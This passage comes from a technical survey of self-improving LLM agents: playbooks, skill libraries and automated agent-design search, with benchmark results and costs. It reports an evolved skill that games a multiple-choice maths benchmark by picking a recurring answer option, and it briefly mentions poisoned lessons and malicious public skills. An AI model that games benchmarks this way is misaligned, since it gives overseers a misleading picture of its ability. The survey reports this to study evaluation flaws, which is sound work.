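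The best evidence for small updates comes from testing ACE without them. On AppWorld's test-normal split, the average of the two measures was 53.3 with no playbook, 56.9 with ACE but no incremental updates, and 70.3 with ACE and incremental updates. The other parts of the method matter less. With no separate Reflector and only one pass through the training tasks, ACE still averaged 55.1 over both splits. Adding the Reflector raised this by 1.7 points, and further passes added another 2.6.

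### What a playbook costs

ACE is quicker to train than methods that rewrite everything. On AppWorld, it took 9,517 seconds to build a playbook, while GEPA took 53,898 seconds to find a prompt, largely because GEPA keeps running candidates on validation tasks. On FiNER, tokens cost $2.90 for ACE and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

In a separate count on AppWorld, ACE used 39 million input tokens and GEPA used 204 million. ACE went through the training tasks only once for this count, but its best score came from a set-up that allowed five passes. If token use grows in proportion, five passes would use nearly as many tokens as GEPA. One pass achieves most of the gain, so ACE can still use far fewer tokens than GEPA if a score two or three points below its best is acceptable.

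A long playbook also makes every later task more expensive. With ACE, the agent read about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, more than twice as many as with GEPA's prompt. Most of this text is repeated, so model companies can cache it and charge less for it. In a test with GPT-5.1, 92% of the input came from the cache, which cut input costs by 83%.

### Storing every lesson and retrieving a few

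*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids both rewriting old lessons and using a long prompt. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. It then extracts strategies from a success or warnings from a failure, and stores each one as an item with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. The system adds new items without merging or deleting old ones. Before the next task, it uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier tasks and puts only the lessons from those tasks in the prompt.

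The store can therefore grow without making the prompt longer. But a lesson only helps if the search finds it. Another of ACE's example entries is an instruction to keep requesting pages of results until none are left. The agent in that example was counting playlists, but the advice applies just as well to payments or emails. ACE shows it to the agent in every task, while a search for similar tasks could easily miss it.

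Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. When the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons, Flash reached 51.8% on WebArena, though the extra runs take more compute. ACE was tested on different benchmarks and models, so these results don't show which method is better.

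Learning from failures as well as successes helped. On the shopping tasks, Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both. An older method that stores successful routines fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues also gave it failed runs, probably because it had no way to mark them as things to avoid.

### When the feedback is wrong

None of these methods can learn much from a mistake that it doesn't detect. On AppWorld, ACE scored only about 2 points lower when it wasn't given correct solutions, because code that fails usually produces an error message. On FiNER, a wrong category looks like a right one. Without answers, ACE scored 71.1% there, barely above the original 70.7%, and only 67.3% when it learned during the test. Formula is a puzzling exception, since ACE gained 15.5 points on it without answers.

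Occasional errors seem to do little damage. The judge in ReasoningBank was right about 72.7% of the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates. Zhang and colleagues went further and told ACE's Reflector to give harmful advice on purpose. When it did so at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER was 76.1% instead of 78.3%. When it did so at every step, accuracy was 66.7%, which is worse than having no playbook. (This advice was bad in general. An attacker who plants a lesson can aim it at one particular action.)

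It is less clear whether playbooks help when the tasks have less in common. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* that researchers typically report wins for such methods on a single benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on several kinds of question, but all their results for agents come from AppWorld, where the same apps recur across tasks.

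In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) tested ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with a wider mix of tools and tasks. The agent encountered each task only once. Hu found no consistent improvement over agents that didn't learn.

To look for the reason, Hu audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and the audit also found good evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. Hu chose these tasks because agents failed them, so we can't infer from them how much of Toolathlon is faulty. But a Reflector works mostly on tasks like these. If it attributed failures on the other 39 to the agent, its lessons would probably be wrong, and ACE would add them to the playbook anyway.

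Hu also tested whether the part of ACE that writes the playbook could itself learn from one task to the next. Two versions of ACE kept a memory for this, but neither reliably beat its ordinary counterpart on AppWorld. With a smaller model, one of them wrote a much larger playbook and did worse.

This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' view that models do better with long, detailed notes because they can pick out what is relevant. Their results on FiNER don't strongly support it either, since ACE scored 78.6% with the playbook limited to 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a limit of 100,000. They accept that some tasks, such as HotpotQA and the Game of 24, need only brief instructions.

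### Letting the agent choose how to keep notes

The right length and format for the notes therefore seem to depend on the task, but ACE always keeps a list and updates it one task at a time. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* that this bloats the playbook, because the Curator never reorganises what it has learned. Their method, MCE, searches for a good note-keeping procedure as well as good notes.

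MCE uses two agents. One writes the procedure, which is a folder of instructions and scripts, after looking through earlier procedures and how well they did. The other agent follows the procedure. It reads a batch of traces and produces the notes, which can be any mixture of text files and code. They might be a page of rules, or a large reference file with a program that selects the relevant parts for each question. Formally, MCE looks for

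s* = argmax over s of J_val(c*_s), where c*_s = argmax over c of J_train(c; s)

Here s is a procedure, c is a set of notes that an agent following s could produce, and J_train and J_val are the scores on training and validation tasks. The best procedure is the one whose notes work best on tasks that the second agent didn't learn from. Finding it exactly would take far too many runs, so each round produces one new procedure and set of notes, and MCE keeps the notes only if they beat the previous best on the validation tasks.

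Ye and colleagues tested MCE on finance, chemistry, medicine, law and AI safety. Its final notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. It scored 5.6% to 53.8% higher than the best earlier methods, and 16.9% higher on average. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50 to 58.5 is a 17% gain. MCE also trained 13.6 times faster than ACE and needed 4.8 times fewer rollouts, even though it reached a higher training score.

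It is hard to tell how much of MCE's lead over ACE comes from evolving the procedure. MCE also learns from many traces at once and tests its notes on validation tasks before keeping them, while ACE learned from one task at a time without such a test. With validation tasks that had known answers, ACE could have rejected the kind of playbook that lowered its FiNER score.

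## How do skill libraries grow, and do self-written skills help?

ACE gives the model its whole playbook on every task, whereas a skill library lists only each skill's name and a one-line description. The model opens a skill when it seems relevant to the task. Like ReasoningBank's store, the library can grow without filling the prompt, but here the model itself has to recognise when it needs a skill.

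In the format Anthropic published in October 2025, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, description and instructions. The folder can also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public repositories and marketplaces, with some double counting. Of the 767,430 skills the researchers could download, 60% contained only SKILL.md.

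### The life of a skill

Suppose the online shop's returns agent has a skill library.

1. The agent often gets partial returns wrong when the customer used a discount code, because it refunds the full price of the item. In one trace it gets the refund right by spreading the discount over the whole order. The evolver extracts this procedure and leaves out the customer's name and the order number.
2. The evolver names the skill "discounted-partial-returns" and describes it in one line: use this when a customer returns some of the items from a discounted order.
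3. It stores the instructions in SKILL.md, together with a short script that does the arithmetic.
4. Another customer sends back one of three discounted shirts. The agent sees the description in its list and opens the skill. (In some systems, a search program chooses the skills instead.)
5. The agent follows the instructions and runs the script.
6. Later traces show that the script also spreads the discount over the delivery fee, so the evolver corrects it.
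7. The shop stops issuing discount codes, and the evolver deletes the skill.

The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) warns that growing libraries tend to collect conflicting and redundant skills, which waste tokens and apply poorly to new tasks. Deleting skills is easy to neglect because an unused skill does no obvious damage.

### From Minecraft to the web

Most of these steps go back to Voyager (2023), in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing programs. An automatic curriculum proposed each task based on the agent's inventory and location. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task and revised it using the game's response and any errors, until a separate GPT-4 call judged the task complete. Voyager then saved the program in a skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new task, it retrieved the five closest matches, and new programs could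 call old ones.

The researchers removed or replaced these components one at a time. With a random curriculum, the agent found 93% fewer kinds of item, and without the check on whether a task was complete, it found 73% fewer. Without the library, the agent made progress at first and then levelled off. That plateau makes sense if later tasks build on earlier ones, as they do in Minecraft, where you need a wooden pickaxe to get the stone for a better one.

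Agent Workflow Memory (2024) brought the idea to websites. It extracts routines from traces and replaces the specific details with placeholders, so that a search for one particular product becomes a routine for searching for any product. The routines are text that goes into the prompt. They raised success on WebArena from 23.5% to 35.5%. (This is the older method that did worse in Ouyang and colleagues' test when it also learned from failed runs.)

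SkillWeaver (2025) returned to storing skills as code. Its agent explores a website, proposes skills that might be useful, practises them, and turns the successful attempts into functions, which it tests and debugs before storing. Its success rate on WebArena rose by 31.8% in relative terms. Functions written by a strong agent also raised weaker agents' success rates by up to 54.3%.

### How SkillOpt edits a skill

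Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, don't grow a library at all. They improve a single skill document for each kind of task, in small steps:

1. The frozen model attempts a batch of training tasks with the current skill.
2. A second model, the optimiser, reads the failures and the successes separately, in small groups. Failures suggest corrections, and successes show what the skill should preserve. The optimiser reads traces in groups because a single trace tends to produce a fix for that one case.
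3. The optimiser proposes edits, each of which adds, deletes or replaces a passage. In the version that *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes, an edit to existing text must match exactly one passage, or the software won't apply it.
4. The optimiser merges the proposals, ranks them by how useful it expects them to be, and keeps only the top few. By default this limit shrinks as training goes on.
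5. The gate keeps the edited skill only if it scores higher than the current one on the validation tasks. SkillOpt records rejected edits along with the change in score, so that the optimiser can avoid proposing them again.

After each full pass through the training data, the optimiser also compares results on the same tasks under the previous pass's skill and the current one. It then writes longer-term advice into a part of the document that ordinary edits can't change. This advice also has to pass the gate.

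The limit on edits is meant to prevent the kind of collapse that Dynamic Cheatsheet suffered. The gate was strict. The final skills contained only one to four accepted edits and were 300 to 2,000 tokens long.

*Trace2Skill* (2026) collects many traces, proposes a change to the skill for each one in parallel, and merges the changes into a single new skill. It puts widely applicable rules in SKILL.md and rarer details in other files in the folder. Merging favours lessons that many traces share. But all the proposals start from the same skill, so unlike in SkillOpt, no proposal can be based on the effects of another.

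Yang and colleagues compared these methods on six benchmarks, which covered question answering, spreadsheets, documents, maths and simulated household tasks. SkillOpt had the best score, or tied for it, in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. These are the average scores for GPT-5.5 without an agent harness:

| Skill | Six benchmarks | Without the maths benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 63.0 |
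| Written by a model in one go | 66.5 | 71.7 |
| Trace2Skill | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| GEPA | 73.4 | 79.4 |
| Written by a person | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| SkillOpt | 82.3 | 85.4 |

Human-written skills raised scores by about 15 points, while SkillOpt raised them by 23.5. More than half of that difference comes from the maths benchmark LiveMathematicianBench, where SkillOpt scored 66.9 and the human-written skill scored 38.4.

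A later, simplified version of SkillOpt lets the optimiser browse the traces as files, looks for patterns that many traces share, and keeps the validation gate. It reportedly scores 8.8 points higher than the full method on the maths benchmark with GPT-5.5, so some of SkillOpt's other components may be unnecessary.

### Do expert-written skills help?

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much good skills help agents. It has 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software engineering, each with a set of human-written skills and a program that checks the result. The skills are supposed to teach a type of task without giving away the answer. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without.

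With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. Very long instructions added almost nothing, although only five tasks had them. These results are something of a best case because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality.

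Part of the gain comes from learning how the grader works. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the tasks, skills and graders line by line. One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate, and the grader accepts only answers within 10 metres of its own. Zhang and Long tried three ways of measuring the distance, and the only one that passed uses a specific map projection that the skill names but the task doesn't. The success rate was 4.9% without the skill and 77.1% with it. They found only three tasks that clearly leave out something the grader requires and the skill supplies. Excluding those tasks lowered the average gain in their data from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

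They also looked at the tasks where skills seemed to do harm (Li and colleagues had reported 13). None of the losses in their own data was statistically significant, while 26 tasks showed a significant gain. With at most three runs per condition, real harm would be hard to detect, so these results don't show that skills are harmless.

### What happens when agents write their own

Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. One session of the agent read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills. All three combinations they tested did worse with these skills than with none.

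Other papers report smaller effects on SkillsBench. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, and *SkillEvolver* (2026) reports a small gain. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) quotes scores of 42.9% with self-written skills and 45.5% without, which it attributes to Tao's *Skill∞* (2026). The SkillsBench paper itself gives different figures.

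| Source | No skills | Self-written skills | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | −8.1 |
| Li and colleagues: Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | −11.3 |
| Li and colleagues: Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | −11.5 |
| *SoK*, earlier version | – | – | −1.3 |
| Mitra and Saluja, quoting Tao | 45.5 | 42.9 | −2.6 |
| *SkillEvolver* | 29.9 | 32.0 | +2.1 |

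Scores from different rows aren't comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in the version an earlier paper used, and that some of those 79 have changed. But each row compares the same tasks with and without skills, and in these comparisons no first draft raised the score by more than about two points.

Skill drafts can improve a lot with practice. SkillEvolver writes its skills after working on training tasks, then revises them. Its skills scored 48.2% before revision and 56.9% after one round, compared with 43.6% for the human-written skills. A simpler skill writer with the same training tasks reached only 33.9%, so access to those tasks doesn't by itself explain the gain.

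SkillEvolver's lead over human-written skills is less certain. It came out on top in the paper that introduced it, but when Tao ran it, it scored 54.5% and the human-written skills scored 56.4%. Tao's own method, in which an agent follows a written procedure for improving skills and also uses that procedure to improve itself, scored highest, at 60.7%.

### Evolved skills against a few human-written lines

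In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), who had no method of their own to promote, ran four models on 1,872 test tasks from nine benchmarks, changing one thing at a time across nearly 900,000 runs. They tested each model under four conditions: no skill, a skill written in one go, a SkillOpt skill, and a Trace2Skill skill. In the main experiment, the small model Qwen3.5-9B wrote all the skills.

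They also varied the harness in four steps. The first used only the benchmark's own prompt. The second added a standard format for answers and tool calls, the third returned errors to the model and allowed up to three retries, and the fourth had the model revise its work once.

Trace2Skill started from a human-written skill of 17 to 85 words on most benchmarks, and a validation gate decided whether to replace it. The evolved version failed to beat these few lines on five of seven benchmarks. The lines also beat SkillOpt by 10 to 15 points on three question-answering benchmarks. The table shows how often each kind of skill changed the score by at least five points, and how many more tokens the agent used:

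| Skill | Better | Worse | Little change | Median extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one go | 15 | 12 | 69 | 106% |
| SkillOpt | 14 | 21 | 61 | 94% |
| A few human-written lines | 28 | 4 | 48 | 4% |

The last row covers only benchmarks where the gate chose the human-written lines, which may make those lines look slightly better than they are. On one version of HotpotQA, the gate wrongly rejected an evolved skill that scored 11.6 points higher than the human-written one on the test tasks.

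Much of what the short skills taught was how to format answers. On SQuAD, where the answer has to be a phrase from a given passage, an 18-word instruction to return the shortest correct phrase raised Qwen's score by 66.2 points with the most basic harness. With the third harness, the gain was 2.2 points because the harness already enforced short answers. Even without the skill, 96% of Qwen's replies contained the right answer. A skill's reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the harness already does.

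An evolved skill can raise a benchmark score without making the agent better at the task. In LiveMathematicianBench, which is multiple choice, one answer option recurs across questions and is correct whenever it appears. One evolved skill of 2,603 words included a rule for picking it. On the 53 questions with that option, Qwen's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5%, and on the other 71 it fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 35% to 56%, even though Qwen got worse at the questions that required maths. SkillOpt had its largest lead over human-written skills on this same benchmark. Jin and colleagues didn't examine the skill behind that result, but it would be worth checking for the same shortcut.

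Skills can also fail when another model uses them. GPT-5.6-sol answered 62.0% of questions correctly on a version of HotpotQA that supplies the evidence, but only 13.6% when given a SkillOpt skill that Qwen had written. 74% of its replies still contained the right answer, but the skill made it fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. Transfer from a larger model to smaller ones worked better in tests by Yang and colleagues, where a spreadsheet skill trained on GPT-5.4 helped every smaller GPT model they tried.

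Using Qwen to write the skills does not fully explain Jin and colleagues' poor results, although Yang and colleagues used a much stronger model as the optimiser. Jin and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks by having GPT-5.6-sol write the skills instead. On a benchmark of customer-service procedures, Trace2Skill now beat the human-written lines by 5.4 points, but SkillOpt did 6 points worse than when Qwen wrote its skill. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the stronger writer made almost no difference, but letting Qwen look things up helped a lot. Qwen scored 5.0% without a skill, 6.3% with a skill containing facts from its training tasks, and 60.0% when it could request relevant passages.

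### Where evolved skills did help

Qwen's own SkillOpt skill raised success on the customer-service procedures by 13 to 15 points with each of the first three harnesses. Without it, the agent sometimes made a payment when a required condition hadn't been met. The payment went through without an error message, so a harness that returns errors couldn't flag the mistake. SkillOpt added the missing check to the skill.

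*Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* compares skills with other parts of the harness. Its agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and solved 65.9% of the benchmark's 89 command-line tasks before any evolution. The evolver read the traces but never saw the test results, so it had to work out for itself what had gone wrong. The experiments allowed it to change one part of the harness at a time, with more or less text:

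| What the evolver changed | Less text | More text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 66.0 | 60.1 |
| Memory | 65.1 | 60.5 |
| Skills | 70.6 | 68.2 |

New tools lowered the score to 59.4%, though the experiments tested them in only one form. The prompts and memories mostly contained advice that Opus already followed, such as saving intermediate results, and the agent had to read this advice on every task. It opened skills only when it chose to, so a useless skill did less harm.

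With up to six skills, the average rose to 72.2%. Five evolution runs from the same starting point produced quite different skills and scored between 69.7% and 74.8%. All five beat the original agent, so the gain from skills is probably more than luck. But the runs differed by up to five points, so smaller differences are hard to trust, such as the 1.6 points between allowing three skills and six. The designers also chose their settings using scores on the same 89 tasks, so the best results are probably somewhat too high.

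### Bad skills and unread skills

A self-written skill can fail because its content is bad, or because the agent doesn't open it or follow it (weaker models often struggle with both). Li and colleagues found examples of each in traces from SkillsBench. In one task, the agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. It guessed that the measurements were in millimetres, then wrote a skill that stated this as fact and included a script to convert them. The next session ran the script and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, according to the grader. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, but the second session had still relied on a guess without checking it.

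Li and colleagues read 12 traces from Codex and Gemini CLI, and 10 of them never mentioned the self-written skills. They chose traces with unusually large differences in score, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens. An agent that never opens its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet these two combinations lost more than 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most about 3 of those points.

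Agents usually did open the human-written skills in SkillsBench, where each task comes with only a few. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the choice harder. Its agents did best when they had to load the right skills, worse when they could decide for themselves, and worse again when the list included irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. (Public collections can also contain malicious skills.)

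The Terminal-Bench experiments tested content and loading together. The designers added a skill that told the agent how to check its work before submitting it. One version gave generic advice, such as trying empty inputs. The other, which they wrote after studying the agent's failures, asked about particular assumptions, such as whether the package manager still worked after an installation. They tested each version with and without a line in the prompt that reminded the agent to read it:

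| Checking skill | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Targeted | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Without a checking skill, the agent scored 72.2%. The reminder raised the share of tasks on which the agent opened the targeted skill from 25% to 91%, and the score rose by about two points. With the generic skill, the reminder lowered the score by about the same amount. These changes are smaller than the five-point spread between evolution runs, but they fit the idea that reading skills more often helps an agent only if the skills are good.

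## How can a program search for a better agent design?

Prompts, playbooks and skills change what the model reads, but they mostly don't change the order of the agent's steps. Design search changes how many times the software calls the model, in what order, and what checks or votes happen between calls.

For a short programming exercise, the simplest agent design calls the model once and submits whatever it writes. A more elaborate design has the model write three programs and choose one, runs that program on a test case, and has the model fix it if the test fails. This design uses the same model but calls it at least four times. Until 2024, people mostly worked out such designs by hand.

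### A meta agent that writes other agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, argue that a search should treat each design as a program, because code can express any combination of prompts, tools and control flow. In their method, Meta Agent Search, one model (the meta agent) writes agents for another model to run:

1. The archive starts with a handful of known designs and their scores. One asks the model to reason step by step, another takes several answers and picks the most common, and another has copies of the model debate.
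2. The meta agent reads the whole archive, describes a new idea, and writes it as one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Ready-made code handles routine jobs such as sending prompts to the model.
3. The meta agent reviews its draft twice, to check that the design is new and to correct mistakes.
4. The new agent runs on the validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error and tries to repair it, up to five times.
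5. The design joins the archive with its score, and the meta agent starts on the next one.

A design joins the archive even if it scores badly, because it may still contain an idea that a later design can use. The meta agent never changes, unlike in later systems where agents edit their own code.

One search used puzzles from ARC, the older, non-interactive relative of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the agent has to write a program for the rule that turns one grid into the other. In the best design the search found, the model writes several candidate programs. In further calls, it criticises them, sometimes as an expert on a single quality such as simplicity and sometimes as a simulated human reviewer. The model then revises its programs, and the agent combines the best answers into a final one. The pattern of drafting, revising and combining first appeared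 in round 3 of the search, and the ideas behind the feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search builds new designs from earlier ones in its archive.

With GPT-3.5 running the agents, this design solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-made design. These are the results on four other benchmarks, with a separate search for each:

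| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Prompt search (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The margins of error are about three points on the last three benchmarks, so the gains on MMLU and GPQA could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of these questions, and a new design can't supply that knowledge.

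Some designs also worked on other tasks. The search found one on MGSM that scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the best hand-made design scored 43.6%. Another raised the reading score from 65.8 to 71.9. On the science questions, none of the three transferred designs beat the best hand-made one.

### How AFlow searches a tree

In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) also write agent designs as code and call them workflows. They argue that a long list of past designs is a poor guide for a model trying to improve on them. AFlow instead arranges its workflows in a tree, where each one differs from its parent by a single change. The model can build workflows with "operators", ready-made steps such as voting between answers, reviewing and revising, or testing code.

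The search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It starts from a blank workflow that makes one call. Suppose that after a few rounds the three best workflows score 80, 78 and 75, and the blank one scores 70. The next round might go as follows, again with made-up scores.

**Select.** AFlow picks a workflow to improve from these four. The probability of picking workflow i is

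P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

Here n is the number of workflows to choose from, s_i is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow the same chance, and the second favours high scores. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, the probabilities are 55%, 27%, 12% and 6%. The blank workflow always stays among the choices, so the search can start afresh if it gets stuck. (The paper's appendix swaps the two values. The best workflow would then have a 38% chance and the blank one 14%.)

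**Expand.** Suppose AFlow picks the workflow that scored 78, which writes one program and tests it. An optimiser model reads the workflow's code, a log of its answers, and a record of the changes tried on it in earlier rounds. The model then makes one change to the workflow, so that it writes three programs and chooses one to test.

**Evaluate.** The new workflow runs five times on the validation tasks and averages 82.

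AFlow adds the workflow to the tree and notes in the parent's record that this change raised the score from 78 to 82. If AFlow picks the parent again, the optimiser can use this record of which changes worked or failed.

AFlow stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the three best workflows stay the same for five rounds.

In AFlow's run on GSM8K, the best workflow came from adding operators in rounds 2 and 3 and improving prompts in rounds 8 and 10. Other branches failed. Round 5 added a reviewer that changed answers without any reasoning of its own, and round 14 had the model rephrase each problem, which made it focus too much on discounts. The operators were useful but not necessary, since AFlow still reached 93.1% on GSM8K without them and developed something like voting on its own.

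### What AFlow gained, and at what price

Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimiser and GPT-4o mini to run the workflows. These are the scores on held-out tasks:

| Benchmark | One call | Vote among five answers | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
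| MBPP (Python) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

Voting had the best average score of the hand-made designs, and AFlow beat it by 4.3 points, which the abstract gives as a relative gain of 5.7%. AFlow's largest lead was on MBPP, where its workflow is the elaborate design described at the start of this section. Part of that lead probably comes from that workflow's testing step, which runs each draft on one of the problem's own test cases.

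Meta Agent Search did worse on average than a single model call. This is strange because the method's archive normally starts with step-by-step reasoning, which averaged 74.7 in the same tests. A search that can return one of its starting designs shouldn't often score below them, so the rerun may understate how well the method can perform.

Workflows also transferred between models, though not perfectly. On HumanEval, GPT-4o mini scored 90.8% with a workflow that AFlow had found using DeepSeek-V2.5, and 94.7% with one found using GPT-4o mini itself.

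Zhang and colleagues report that AFlow's workflows let smaller models beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55% of its running cost. That figure excludes the cost of searching for the workflow. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), which used AFlow as a baseline, puts the search cost at about $44 for one workflow with the recommended settings.

### Does the archive help?

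Hu and colleagues saw later designs reuse earlier ideas, but this doesn't show that the search would have done worse without them. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by changing only what the meta agent could see. Each search lasted 30 rounds, and they ran each version three times. These are the average scores of the chosen designs on held-out questions:

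| What the meta agent sees | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (best starting design) | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| Every earlier design | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

All three searches did better on average than no search, but showing the meta agent the full archive of its earlier designs helped least. It did better when it saw only the best seven designs, or when it ignored its earlier work and made 30 separate attempts. On held-out questions, seeing the best seven was no better on average than ignoring earlier work. As with Chen's simple prompt search, much of the gain may come from making many attempts and keeping the best.

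Three runs is a small sample, and the MGSM results varied by several points between runs. The full archive scored more than ten points lower on MGSM, while the gaps on the other benchmarks were small.

### Are the designs different from each other?

A search produces dozens of designs and normally keeps one. If different designs were good at different questions, it might be better to keep several and send each question to the most suitable one. To check whether they were, El and colleagues listed which training questions each design got right and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap was often high, especially when the meta agent saw the seven best designs and produced similar ones.

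In the searches that ignored earlier designs, the best single design in each run solved an average of 56.2% of the MGSM training questions. The 90 designs together solved 95.3%, counting a question as solved if at least one design got it right. To reach that combined score in practice, a developer would need to know in advance which design to trust on each question. The combined score on GPQA, 94.4%, means even less, because those questions are multiple choice and 90 designs that guessed at random would get nearly every one right at least once.

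### When does a search pay for itself?

A new design has to earn back the cost of finding it. El and colleagues compare designs by the cost of each correct answer:

(C₀ + n × c) / (n × a)

C₀ is the cost of the search, n is the number of questions the agent will answer, c is the running cost per question, and a is the accuracy. As n grows, the search cost matters less and the formula approaches c/a, the running cost per correct answer. So if a design raises accuracy by 8% in relative terms, roughly what the search achieved on MMLU, it can only lower the cost per correct answer if it raises the running cost per question by less than 8%.

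Designs found by search usually cost more to run than the starting designs. On DROP and MMLU, the search that ignored earlier designs broke even after about 15,000 questions. In every other case, no number of questions was enough to break even. This includes MGSM, where accuracy rose by about a third but the running cost evidently rose by more.

This test is harsh for tasks where mistakes are expensive, because a wrong answer counts only as wasted tokens. That is reasonable if a verifier can catch and discard the answer. But the online shop would lose money on every wrong refund, so a few points of accuracy could be worth far more to it than the cost of the extra model calls.

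### From one design to a stock of workflows

Several later methods build on AFlow's search. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) has a second model revise each proposed workflow before it runs, and records each workflow's cost as well as its score. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies tree search to skill folders, with one search for their structure and another for their content. *MoFlow* (2026) optimises workflows for several objectives at once, which Hu and colleagues had suggested as future work.

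*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) has an agent develop another agent within a time limit, without a fixed search procedure. In the more successful runs, the developing agent spent longer on the design between evaluations and used the scorer sparingly. In weaker runs, it often settled on a minimal agent too early. Other runs ran out of time during an evaluation and lost all their answers.

Meta Agent Search and AFlow each end with one design for a whole benchmark. *FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a workflow for each task. It turns each successful workflow into a function, then adds the function to a bank of skills if it runs, passes any available tests and contains no banned operations. On a later task, FlowEvo can run a stored skill directly, show it to the model as a guide for a new workflow, or start from scratch.

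This works best when tasks recur. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a skill for heating one object and putting it away can run again with another object. With GPT-4o mini, FlowEvo completed 85.6% of the tasks, compared with 59.2% for AFlow and 53.0% for Meta Agent Search, and it used about a third as many tokens. Ren and colleagues also added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
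| Plain agent | 33.6 |
| Stores skills but can't use them | 38.8 |
| Can use them | 80.6 |
| Also drops harmful skills | 85.6 |

Most of the gain comes from reuse. Oddly, storing skills without using them added five points. Ren and colleagues think storing them improves the agent's other memories, but this increase could also be due to chance, as could the last five points. In one run, FlowEvo dropped a skill because tasks succeeded 2 times out of 14 with it and 1 time out of 3 without it, which is very little evidence.

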